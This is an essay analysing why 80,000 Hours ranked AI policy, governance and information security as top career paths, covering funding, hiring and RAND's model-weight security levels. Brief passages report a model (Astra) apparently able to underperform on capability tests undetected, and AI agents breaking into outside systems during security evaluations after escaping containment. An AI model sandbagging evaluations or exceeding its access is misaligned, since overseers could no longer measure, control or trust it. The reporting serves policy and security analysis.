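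A commenter who claimed an inside view of Washington pressed that last point against Flynn. China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier, and American think tanks were starting to hire. The commenter argued that if people worried about long-term risks kept quiet, governments would still make policy, but with less thought. Those who spoke early would also gain influence and could get officials to think about safety before military advantage. Another commenter doubted that clever outsiders could work out a strategy by theorising. He thought ten of them theorising about the medical establishment would produce nonsense that an experienced insider could refute in minutes.

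The objections seem stronger than Flynn's case for waiting, since some of what he wanted to know could only be learned inside the institutions. For most newcomers, though, the dispute made little difference to their next job, because Flynn and his critics would both have advised them to work in government. They disagreed mainly about whether newcomers should push for anything once there. Flynn's post is now labelled "No longer endorsed".

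### How the jobs were created

FHI's strategy programme aimed to be the first group where researchers on these questions worked side by side. Flynn later became founding assistant director of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, according to Brookings' *Carrick Flynn*. The centre existed by January 2019, when Helen Toner, one of its research affiliates, was already on the founding team of a much larger organisation in Washington.

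The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) backed it with $55 million over five years. Georgetown University's *Largest US Center on Artificial Intelligence and Policy Comes to Georgetown* described it as the biggest of its kind in the country. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency.

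In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy explained why it funded the center. It expected demands for government action to become more frequent if AI kept progressing quickly, and thought the details of that action could matter a great deal. It also thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. Its reservations, which resembled Flynn's, were that useful advice might not yet be possible and that a think tank drawing attention to AI might bring on premature regulation. Open Philanthropy went ahead partly because it trusted Matheny to be careful.

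CSET planned to train people for key policy jobs as well as publish research. In 2021 it received another $8 million from Open Philanthropy, and then $38.9 million more, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. With the earlier grant, the total came to nearly $102 million. When CSET announced the last grant, it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports.

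Hiring was difficult even when there was money for salaries. Remco Zwetsloot, who helped recruit CSET's staff in 2019, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that people who knew the technology well often had no policy experience, so hiring them was risky. It was easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He wanted to send the technical people somewhere to learn about government, but there were very few programmes for this.

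Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a fellowship, which Zwetsloot ran. Applications closed in September 2021. Fellows bound for think tanks or federal agencies would train for about seven hours a week for eight weeks, while those bound for Congress would train full time in Washington for three weeks. Fellows then had to find an office willing to host them. Open Philanthropy set aside $2,869,940 for the 2022 cohort, and 15 fellows started work on AI or biosecurity, or about $191,000 per fellow.

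Similar schemes had never had trouble placing people. Open Philanthropy noted that 100 congressional offices were interested in 30 fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2019, and that TechCongress fellows received seven offers each in 2020. This is good evidence that offices wanted free technical help, but not that they would have paid for it, and fellows who want to stay in government eventually need someone to pay them.

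The programme became independent in 2022 as the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Most of its fellows earned $105,000 a year in 2023, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot said he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as a separate organisation. It had more than 85 fellows and alumni by the time it advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. For people who aren't ready to apply for a job, *How can I work on AI policy?* recommends an introductory governance curriculum from AI Safety Fundamentals.

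### One donor's network in Washington

In October 2023 these placements became controversial. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, had one who came straight from OpenAI. A week later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that most of the city's new AI think tanks also had links to effective altruism.

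Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the attention to extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said Congress might make only one serious attempt at AI legislation before losing interest. A spokesman for RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, replied that analysts could discuss both kinds of harm. This is true, but it doesn't address Venkatasubramanian's point about how little time lawmakers have.

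The critics also suspected that the network's proposals would help big AI companies. Raji thought only a few firms could cope with having to get a licence before building advanced AI. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said such rules would burden the largest developers and leave smaller ones free, because smaller ones build less dangerous systems. Who is right depends largely on the threshold at which the rule applies. A high threshold would exempt a start-up with a small model, but it would face a new obstacle if it later tried to compete with OpenAI.

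Open Philanthropy had close ties to two of the companies that might benefit. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant, sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky was married to its president. Levine said that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, while Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. These are decent answers to the charge of greed, but people may still trust a company too much because they know and like those who run it.

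Some ethics experts objected to the arrangement itself. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. Zwetsloot replied that Horizon pursued no policy goals, didn't send fellows to particular offices and didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon was independent. Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies.

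However, Politico found an August 2022 document saying the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though applicants didn't need to hold any particular worldview. Open Philanthropy also announced the fellowship on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it said it hoped to help grow the community working on policy related to its longtermist priorities. Advertising there could bring in many fellows who shared those priorities, even if the selection process ignored applicants' beliefs.

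Open Philanthropy published its grants and Horizon listed its fellows' placements online, so Fortune's (2023) description of the influence as covert seems too strong for the fellowship. But a colleague in Congress might not have known who funded a fellow from the "Horizon Institute", and David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. Tax filings don't fully show where the money comes from either. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a third-party compilation, lists $11.8 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, out of the $30.1 million that Horizon received from 2022 to 2024. Over half of the total came through organisations that pass on gifts from other donors.

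Supporters and critics agreed that Washington had too few staff who understood technology. Zwetsloot said government should employ such people permanently, so that it no longer needed programmes like his. Until then, fellows can do useful work, but should be ready to explain who is paying for it.

### Why the path rose

New funding doesn't explain the first-place ranking well. 80,000 Hours put AI policy at the top of its list four months before the CSET grant and about three years before applications for the fellowship closed. Its staff may have known funding was coming, since the organisations were close. But 80,000 Hours moved policy below technical research in March 2022, when CSET's funding had passed $100 million and the first fellows were preparing to start. The funding was still very important to people who wanted to follow the advice, because it gave them somewhere to work.

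Results explain the ranking even less, because there were no fellows to judge in 2018 and most of the later evidence concerns activity, such as the number of reports and placements. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which encourages donations to Horizon, says that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. That's impressive, but Horizon looks for people who want such careers, and fellows can stay in government without improving its decisions. When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked for highlights, Zwetsloot mentioned a fellow who had helped run a programme of free COVID tests and masks. He expected many of the other benefits to be long-term and harder to pin down.

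AI policy probably became a leading recommendation mainly because people expected that governments would soon have to act. Brundage thought policy work was urgent because solutions would take a long time to put into practice and would be easier to agree on before people's positions hardened. 80,000 Hours' *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* argued that a significant number of people should prepare for such work. 80,000 Hours had consulted three senior US officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, and three congressional staffers, among others. They were well placed to explain how government works, but they couldn't know whether people who entered policy work would make AI safer.

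As expected, interest in regulating AI grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. But 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* still reported a lot of uncertainty about which strategies would be best. People who had spent the intervening years in government were well placed to help, but they had to choose which proposals to support without the clear strategy Flynn had wanted them to wait for.

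## Why was governance placed above technical research in 2024?

80,000 Hours gave nine reasons for moving AI governance and policy above technical research in August 2024. To justify the change, they need to show that one more person would usually do more good in governance than in research. Several show only that governance matters a great deal, which would be true even if the field already had all the people it could use.

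| Reason given in August 2024 | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| Governance jobs were multiplying and governments seemed readier to act | Marginal value |
| Governance was a less developed field than technical research | Marginal value |
| AI companies were resisting policies meant to reduce risk | Marginal value, if more advocates could overcome the resistance |
| Governance staff inside AI companies could play critical roles | Importance |
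| Governance also addresses misuse and other risks besides misalignment | Importance |
| Decisions about the pace of AI could give safety researchers more time | Importance |
| Companies might not use new safety methods consistently without rules | Importance |
| Experts were increasingly excited about technical governance | Other people's judgement |
| Many people with technical track records were choosing governance | Other people's judgement |

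The people with technical track records had gone into governance because they thought they could do more there. They may have been right, and they knew technical work better than most career advisers do. But they had probably heard many of the same arguments as 80,000 Hours, so their choices support the ranking less than they seem to. Each of them also took a governance job that a later reader might have filled, which makes the next technical person to join the field slightly less valuable there.

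### More jobs in a younger field

80,000 Hours said the increase in governance jobs was particularly large, but didn't say how many there were. By August 2024 governments had held international summits on AI, the United States had restricted chip exports, President Biden had signed an executive order and the EU had passed its AI Act.

Extra vacancies improve an applicant's chances even if each job does no more good than before. Each job can also become more valuable when governments want to act, because a proposal that is ready at the right moment may become law. Clarke (2023), in *Some talent needs in AI governance*, found that employers were already short of people who could write such proposals, partly because these moments were coming more often. The moments can also be brief. A new president can withdraw an executive order, so someone who trains for three years to carry one out may finish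 after it has been withdrawn.

Fewer new people are training for governance than for technical research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy jobs, and guesses that the number of people who finish them each year is in the mid-hundreds. If that means about 500, technical fellowships will produce four or five times as many people in 2026. This comparison comes from two years after the ranking changed and rests partly on a guess. It also leaves out the number of vacancies, so it doesn't show which area needs people more. At least a few governance programmes accepted fewer people than they had room for, although most had plenty of applicants. This may mean many people are interested but few meet the requirements.

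Carrick Flynn warned in 2017 that a less developed field can also be hard to enter. In 2023, 80,000 Hours still knew of few concrete, public proposals that governments could adopt.

Company resistance is a reason to recruit more advocates only if those advocates can win. In the week of the swap, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a controversial bill to regulate AI, and 80,000 Hours released an interview with a policy lawyer whose organisation had worked on it. The bill never became law. That could mean it needed more supporters, or that more supporters would have made no difference. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours is closer to the first view. In autumn 2026 he wrote that attempts to hold AI companies to account had an impressive record given how little effort had gone into them. If he's right, an extra advocate is still very valuable, but this is a stronger argument for campaigning than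 for writing policy papers.

### Rules and research need each other

80,000 Hours argued that governance would probably matter even after a technical breakthrough, because safety methods only help if companies use them. Governance also needs technical research, since a rule can't require a method that nobody has invented.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have a 50% chance of finding a way to make powerful AI safe in time. Suppose also that, if they do, there's a 20% chance that every important developer will use it. The chance that both happen is

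0.5 × 0.2 = 10%

Raising the chance of adoption by ten percentage points gives 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. Raising the chance of discovery by the same amount gives 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%. Governance does better here because adoption starts out less likely than discovery. If the starting numbers were swapped, research would do better. So this argument supports putting governance first only for people who think that adoption is less likely than discovery, or easier to improve. 80,000 Hours said that effective governance seemed increasingly feasible, which bears on how easy adoption is to improve, but it didn't compare adoption with discovery.

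Governance could also help researchers by slowing AI development down. 80,000 Hours worried in 2024 that competition would push companies to move too fast, and later events support this. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI found in 2026 that its new model Astra was alarmingly good at hacking and paused its biggest training project, but then released Astra even though tests couldn't prove it was safe. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, so an outside rule might have given researchers more time, though extra time helps little unless there are enough researchers to use it.

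80,000 Hours also thought that governance could address more kinds of risk than technical research. Making a model obey its user doesn't stop a user who wants to build a bioweapon, and it might help a dictator. 80,000 Hours mentioned misuse, stable totalitarianism and the possible suffering of digital minds, and thought it plausible, though highly uncertain, that risks other than misalignment made up most of the danger. Its concern about these other risks seems to have grown since. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) reports that the organisation added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list.

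The range of risks that governance covers is a good reason to want governance work but a weaker one for ranking it first. Technical researchers also work on misuse, for example by making it harder to trick a model into giving dangerous advice, and a single policy job rarely covers every risk the field covers. Some rules could also make a power grab easier. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups at the research organisation Forethought, warned on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a badly designed pause could let a president approve or block models one by one and allow only the model that helped the president. He suggested making release depend on outside auditors whom the president can't fire, though somebody would still have to work out what those auditors should test.

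### From a dangerous-capability test to a rule

Designing tests for dangerous abilities in AI systems is a typical job in technical governance. In early 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily let the Alignment Research Center, whose testing programme later became METR, run such tests on new versions of their chatbots before release. 80,000 Hours said at the time that the law might one day require this testing, though it knew of few jobs in auditing.

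As an invented example, suppose a legislator wants to stop companies from releasing models that could break into a hospital's computers, and asks an evaluator at a nonprofit for help. The evaluator first has to turn the worry into something she can measure. She builds an isolated copy of a hospital network, decides what counts as breaking in, and lets the model try 20 times without human help. It fails every time. If the model's true chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is

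(1 − p)²⁰

When p is 14%, this is still about 5%, so at the usual 95% confidence level she can't rule out a model that succeeds about one time in seven. To get that down to one in a hundred, she would need roughly 300 failures in a row. Even that might not be reassuring, because an attacker can also try 300 times, and with a 1% chance on each attempt would have about a 95% chance of getting in at least once.

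The model may also have failed because the evaluator gave it poor tools or too little time. It may have refused because of its safeguards, which someone else might be able to remove with a little extra training. Or it may have failed on purpose. Wiblin reads Astra's system card, OpenAI's published report on the model, as evidence that Astra can pretend to lack an ability without getting caught. A failure, unlike a success, therefore doesn't settle whether a model can do the task.

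The evaluator then helps the legislator's staff write the rule. If the rule only requires companies to test for dangerous hacking ability, each company can choose an easy test. If it names an exact test and a passing score, companies can train their models to barely pass. According to 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, Nvidia did something similar with hardware when it altered one specification of a chip just enough to escape the US export limits of October 2022. The evaluator might therefore suggest that the law require independent testing but let an agency choose the tests and change them. The staff also have to decide who pays the testers, whether companies must test again after an update, and what happens when a model fails.

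Much of this work is explanation, and some people who expected to build things find they mostly write and talk. Several experts told 80,000 Hours that helping technical and policy people understand each other was one of the most useful skills in the path. The steps can also be separate jobs. For example, METR tests models, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, produces standards for evaluating them.

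*Building technology to drive AI governance* argues that the obstacles to governing AI are fundamentally technical. On this view, people with technical skills can currently do more by building better ways to measure AI systems and lower the cost of safety than by doing pure alignment research or going directly into policy. That seems right for chip exports, where politicians mostly agree on the goal. The US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close a loophole that let companies use restricted chips through the cloud. The argument is less convincing for a bill like SB 1047, where people disagreed about whether to have the law at all. One commenter on the post also warned that new tools could create the appearance of accountability without the substance. A certificate based on 20 failed attempts to hack a hospital would be an example.

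### What governance employers wanted

Public evidence about governance hiring is thin. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* calls Clarke's 2023 post by far the most comprehensive public source its author could find, but Clarke spoke to only a few people who were hiring, plus two who knew about technical work.

All the organisations Clarke contacted wanted people who could develop policies, which means deciding what a government or company should do and planning how to get it done. Few people could do both. Someone might be good at judging whether an international agreement would help, but not know which official could start work on it. Some AI companies also wanted people who could build support for new policies among their own staff.

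Technical researchers who could handle vague questions were especially scarce. An organisation can give a contractor a well-defined problem, but a question such as how good decentralised AI training will get is much harder to hand over, because clarifying it is part of the work. Employers also told Clarke that some junior researchers knew too little about how policymaking works or wrote poorly. Others spent too long learning who was doing what in AI governance, which is easy to pick up later. A reader asked which countries these needs came from, since the same person could be highly qualified for policy work in Britain and badly underqualified in India.

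In *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See*, Hazell (2023) described twelve kinds of people he hoped would apply for Open Philanthropy's career grants. They included a chip engineer from a company such as Nvidia, a machine learning researcher who wanted to work on testing models, an information security specialist, a lawyer, and someone with a record of changing policy in Washington. Most of the twelve already had considerable experience. If employers wanted similar people, the growth in jobs may have helped career changers more than students.

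80,000 Hours linked to Hazell's list when it announced the swap. The list is a good guide to what one funder wanted to pay for, but it contains no numbers, so it can't show whether governance had a greater shortage of people than technical research.

Public information about employers' needs had barely improved by 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites newer but unpublished data pointing to a high need for experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy knowledge. Its author is less certain about governance than about any other part of the field. But the number of people on the technical side has clearly grown. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, Heim (2025) recalled that technical AI policy had been a niche four or five years earlier, and guessed that 200 or 300 people had come to hear about it in Washington that day.

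### Government jobs in 2026

80,000 Hours expects the US federal government to be the world's most important regulator of AI. It thinks even fairly junior staff can make a big difference, because politicians often defer to them. But it warns of long hours, low job security and high turnover, and of a culture in Washington where networking and status matter a lot. Someone trying to enter a new policy area there might need 20 to 30 informal conversations before finding a suitable role.

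Party politics closes off many of the jobs. Almost all congressional jobs are partisan, and a past donation to one party can effectively tie an applicant to it. Political appointees in federal agencies tend to have more impact than career civil servants, but they almost always need ties to the president's party, and they leave when the administration does. Civil servants can stay, but they usually take so long to reach senior positions that 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level post. Security clearances can take many months, and current marijuana use will generally disqualify an applicant, even in states where it's legal.

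Getting the job and passing a law may not solve the problem. In a recent poll that 80,000 Hours cites, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Voters also broadly supported action on opioids in the 2010s, and Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018. But those laws mainly addressed prescriptions, and deaths kept rising through 2022 as illegal fentanyl spread. An AI law could likewise address a current danger and miss the next one. A bad law is also much harder to undo than a bad think tank report. In a separate review, 80,000 Hours warns that government staff who work alongside the military may lend legitimacy to dangerous uses of AI.

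State governments move faster than the federal government, and their jobs are less competitive. 80,000 Hours suggests California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington State. But Congress could override state laws and undo years of someone's work, without necessarily replacing those laws with anything stricter. In autumn 2026 Wiblin accused Anthropic of pushing a federal bill that would make it harder to stop dangerous model training. That is a critic's description, but it suggests that the conflict 80,000 Hours noticed in 2024 hasn't gone away.

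Some of the most useful employers outside government don't exist yet. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours that, for advanced AI, "most of the institutions that need to exist don't exist". In aviation, by contrast, the United States has one agency to regulate safety and another to investigate crashes. Muehlhauser wants organisations that independently test AI models, investigate accidents and check companies' safety claims. 80,000 Hours says many of these projects could attract substantial donations if people were willing to start them.

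80,000 Hours expects auditing to grow as more AI regulations come into force, so the prospects of anyone training to be an auditor depend partly on what legislatures do. If politicians block those regulations, auditors will rely on donors and on companies that choose to let them in, as they did in 2023.

### Why only technical governance is a key bottleneck

In its June 2026 list, 80,000 Hours labelled technical governance a key bottleneck, but not policy research or US government work. It gave no reasons, but the three career reviews suggest some.

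The 80,000 Hours review of technical governance claims that there are far more open jobs than people qualified to fill them. It says that even a bachelor's degree in computer science is often highly valued in Washington, and that a single widely read analysis of a technical issue can quickly establish someone as an expert. A shortage could last partly because people with these skills can earn much more at AI companies, and the pay gap widens with seniority. The review doesn't say how many jobs are open, so readers can't check the size of the shortage.

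The 80,000 Hours review of policy research makes no similar claim about vacancies. It repeats a 2023 warning from several experts that much AI governance research might be useless. Results take a long time to appear. Even after a government adopts a policy, it's usually hard to know whether a particular paper made a difference or whether the policy was any good.

The review's best example of success is CSET, the Georgetown think tank. Its researchers began studying export controls in 2019, when most policymakers weren't thinking about AI, and were ready to testify to Congress once interest grew. Early research can therefore be useful, but the example doesn't show how many other studies went unused. A field like this may still need excellent researchers, but if much of its existing research achieves nothing, it would be odd to call a shortage of researchers its main constraint.

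The lack of a label for US government work is harder to explain, because 80,000 Hours thinks that putting policy into practice is often a bigger bottleneck than inventing it. Perhaps more applicants wouldn't help much. An auditing organisation with money but no qualified candidates can hire the next good applicant, whereas a senator's office that already has an AI adviser probably won't hire a second. Party loyalty rules out many applicants, and White House jobs often go to people with long-standing relationships in government. This would fit the key bottleneck label for US electoral politics, since elections decide which party controls many of these jobs.

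The boundary between technical governance and policy research is still blurry. 80,000 Hours also counts research on chip rules, security standards and dangerous-capability tests as policy research, and both reviews list five of the same employers. One is Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI development. The same research job there could count as relieving a key bottleneck in one review and as policy research, without that label, in the other.

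## Why did information security become a top path in 2023?

80,000 Hours added information security to its priority paths in April 2023 and gave the theft of AI models as a central reason. Rules and safety research can make an AI developer more careful, but they can't restrain someone who steals its model. 80,000 Hours had known this argument since 2019 but still left the path off its top list in 2020.

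### The careful developer and the careless thief

A developer that is worried about a new model can test it for months, train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch how customers use it and switch it off if something goes wrong. These safeguards depend on the developer controlling every copy. Anyone else who gets the weights can run the model without restrictions or monitoring, and avoid most of the expense of developing it. RAND cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, while producing about 750 words with a finished model costs less than half a cent.

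Fear of theft can lead an AI developer to cut safety tests short, even if nobody steals anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is a year ahead of its nearest rival and wants to spend six months on safety tests. If its weights are secure, it can finish the tests and still be six months ahead. But if the rival might steal the model at any moment, the developer could lose its whole lead overnight, so it has a reason to release the model while it is still first. In a footnote to their 2019 post, Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote that they thought a project's leaders would be more willing to run long safety checks if they were confident that nobody would steal the technology in the meantime.

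*Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022), by Ladish and Heim, includes a broader version of the argument. If nobody can secure the development of very advanced AI, many plans for making it safe won't work, so it's worth finding out early whether security is possible. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team at the time.

The argument is weaker if dangerous models are easy to get legally. RAND points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, there's no value in guarding its own copies. Protecting weights therefore matters most while closed models are much more capable than the ones anyone can download.

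The value of security work also depends on which developer it protects. If three companies have equally powerful models, better security at the best-defended one may just lead thieves to target another. An extra security engineer would probably do the most good at a company with a strong model and weak defences, though that company may also be the least interested in hiring one.

### A vacancy that stayed open

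Zabel and Muehlhauser had seen the shortage firsthand. In February 2018 Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time security expert to help its grantees, and it still hadn't found one when they wrote their post in June 2019. Senior people in the industry kept telling them it was a seller's market. Good candidates could earn six or seven figures running large teams at technology companies, whereas this job was an odd mixture of tasks that would do little for their standing in the field. Open Philanthropy also didn't know enough about security to judge applicants well, and it was wary of giving a stranger access to its grantees' weak points.

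One commenter had hired security consultants several times, at perhaps $200 an hour or more, and found it no harder than other hiring. Someone replied that the job was closer to that of a security officer, who could work out which attackers to expect, including governments, and design partly custom defences against them. So the post is evidence of a shortage of unusual senior people, but much weaker evidence of a shortage of security staff in general.

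Zabel and Muehlhauser proposed persuading people who already cared about catastrophic risks to learn security. These people would find the work more attractive than ordinary security experts would, and might pay more attention to state attackers. Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that there was demand for 3 to 15 such people at the time. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years, and plausible that it would exceed 75. They warned that the training would be very hard, and that they didn't know how many of those who tried would succeed.

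80,000 Hours left information security off its priority paths in 2020 because it had investigated the work so little. It also reported a doubt from Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert. On its podcast, Schneier had agreed that security would become increasingly crucial, but he questioned whether it was especially important for AI and biological risks. If he was right, someone who wanted to do good through security might do just as well protecting a power grid or an election.

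RAND's later work partly supports Schneier. It lists 38 ways to steal model weights, and only five are specific to AI. The other 33 include stolen passwords, bribed employees and out-of-date software, which threaten any organisation with valuable secrets. But a career path can be special because of what it protects, even if the daily work is ordinary. Schneier's doubt is a stronger argument against AI companies needing a new kind of security expert than against their needing good ones.

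### What changed by April 2023

By January 2023, 80,000 Hours had published a full career review of information security, so it no longer had reason to leave the path out for lack of investigation. Its staff had also spoken to many people at important organisations, and AI companies in particular often said that security jobs were very important and hard to fill. Many employers wanted people who cared about preventing a catastrophe, but according to Zabel and Muehlhauser, few existing specialists did.

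The employers' testimony is the strongest of these reasons because it concerns how much one more person would add. The preference for people who care about catastrophic risk is harder to assess. An engineer who is worried about AI may notice threats that a colleague would dismiss, or turn down a better-paid job at a bank. But an expert without that worry would probably protect model weights better than a beginner who has it.

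80,000 Hours also liked the path because someone who learned security and never got a job at an AI company would still have skills that other employers wanted. It cited a US government projection that employment of information security analysts would grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031. This is good evidence that the skills would be useful elsewhere, though it doesn't show that AI companies will need more people. If anything, fast growth in the industry makes it harder for small nonprofits to compete for staff.

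Model theft wasn't purely hypothetical by then. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and couldn't be recovered. It cites press reports that Meta's language model leaked in March 2023, a month before 80,000 Hours announced its decision, and that there was a later leak at Mistral, a French developer.

### What RAND thought protection would require

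In 2023 there was no shared account of how much better AI companies' security needed to be. RAND tried to provide one in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which draws on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and describes a level of security to match each class. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

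| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it adds to the staff's work or abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic ability to respond to an incident |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Qualified people available at all times |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A bigger team with varied experience at leading organisations, including against skilled attackers who stay hidden for long periods |
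| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | More of that experience, the ability to find unknown software flaws, and the authority to refuse compromises on security |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A constant search for crucial unknown flaws, probably with help from national security agencies |

Hiring becomes difficult when a company moves from level 2 to level 3. A company can reach level 2 largely by applying the industry's best practices everywhere. At level 3 it has to assume that an attacker may already be inside, perhaps as a disgruntled employee, and it needs people who have dealt with serious attackers before. Few people have that experience, and many of them work for governments or very large technology companies.

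RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. It recommends two layers at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. If an attacker has a chance p of getting through each layer, and the layers really are independent, the chance of getting through all n of them is

pⁿ

As an invented example, suppose a criminal gang has a 20% chance of getting through each layer of security. It would get through two layers 4% of the time. A state with a 60% chance against each layer would get through two layers 36% of the time, four layers 13% of the time and eight layers about 2% of the time. This calculation fails if one administrator holds the keys to every layer, because an attacker could get through them all by bribing that person. This is why RAND strongly emphasises limiting who can access the model weights, and why part of the job is telling researchers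 that they can't have access.

Some experts insisted that weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. They also disagreed about defending against the most capable attackers. One expert might think level 3 was enough against anybody, while another might think no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet achievable in 2024.

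If the pessimists are right, an extra security hire can't stop a superpower from stealing a model it really wants. The hire may still be valuable, because states rarely put that much effort into one operation. RAND's definitions suggest that each leading state can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year but gives top priority to only a handful.

AI companies don't publish their security levels. *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of level 4. If this one person's guess is roughly right, many companies were at the stage where they most needed experienced people.

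### Nearly half of the listed jobs at AI companies

The best-known hiring figure comes from *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026), which analysed AI safety and security jobs that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 645 of the postings, and 314 of those (48.7%) had an information security tag. Software engineering came second with 39.2% and research third with 37.1%. The tags overlap, and about two in five of the security jobs at these companies also called for software engineering.

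Security appeared in 683 postings overall. It was much less prominent outside those six companies, appearing in 369 of 3,009 postings, or about 12%. Demand is therefore concentrated at the companies that hold the most valuable weights, and anyone unwilling to work for a frontier developer will find far fewer openings.

The board lists only jobs that 80,000 Hours thinks could have a high impact, so it leaves out most of an AI company's sales, product and ordinary engineering jobs. The figure therefore doesn't mean that half the people AI companies hire work in security. 80,000 Hours also made security a priority path a month after the data begin, which presumably encouraged its staff to look for security jobs and list them. If so, the share partly reflects 80,000 Hours' own judgement that security is a priority, which makes it weaker evidence for that judgement.

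The count of postings also doesn't show how long the jobs stayed open, or how many jobs there were, since a company could post one job three times or use one posting to hire three people. Still, the figures suggest that Zabel and Muehlhauser's forecast was too cautious. Even if only one in ten of the 683 postings was a separate job of the specialised kind they had in mind, that would be 68 jobs in three years, close to the number they had called merely plausible for a decade.

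Supply seems to have grown more slowly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, also by Zurek, found very few programmes that train people for AI security, but many fellowships for technical researchers. Interest has risen, though. *We need non cybersecurity people too* is by a mentor on computing careers who used to reassure security specialists that they needn't retrain in machine learning. After the AI risk community started to pay more attention to security, people began asking how to retrain in security. The mentor replied that too many security specialists would be a problem too, and that AI risk work also needed people who could build and run ordinary computer infrastructure.

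### When the models can hack

In 2023, the case for working in information security was mostly about preventing people from stealing AI. By 2026, security staff also had to deal with attacks by AI. In April, Anthropic held back a model called Mythos, which it claimed had found flaws in "every major operating system and web browser". The company spent the following weeks working with a small group of partners to repair critical systems. It released a public version eight weeks later, but the US government forced it to disable the model within days, citing national security.

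Models have since completed simulated attacks on computer networks in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The developers had failed to contain their models, so these incidents were more like an insider escaping supervision than the model theft that worried people in 2019.

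AI agents complicate insider security because, as 80,000 Hours notes, an agent may have access to more internal systems than any single employee and can act across them faster than people can intervene. RAND wanted companies to reduce the number of people who could access model weights, but a company that uses thousands of agents to write and test its software may be giving a growing number of them access to sensitive systems. Someone has to decide what each agent can access and notice when it exceeds those limits.

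The same abilities could reduce the need for staff. Finding unknown software flaws is one of the scarce skills that RAND's level 4 requires, and Mythos appears to be very good at it. Developers may need fewer people to search their code if a model can do it continuously. 80,000 Hours says it isn't clear that AI will help attackers more than defenders. Defenders have the advantage of early access, as Anthropic's partners had, but they have to fix the flaws they find before attackers can use them.

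Some of the work will be harder to hand over to AI. A security chief needs the authority to tell the company's leaders that a release must wait, and the experience to judge whether a foreign intelligence service is interested. A company also can't safely put a model in charge of its own containment if it suspects the model is misaligned. Demand is therefore more likely to last for senior people and those who design controls on AI systems than for junior analysts who review alerts. Zurek was unsure enough about this to ask for a forecast before judging how valuable new training programmes would be.

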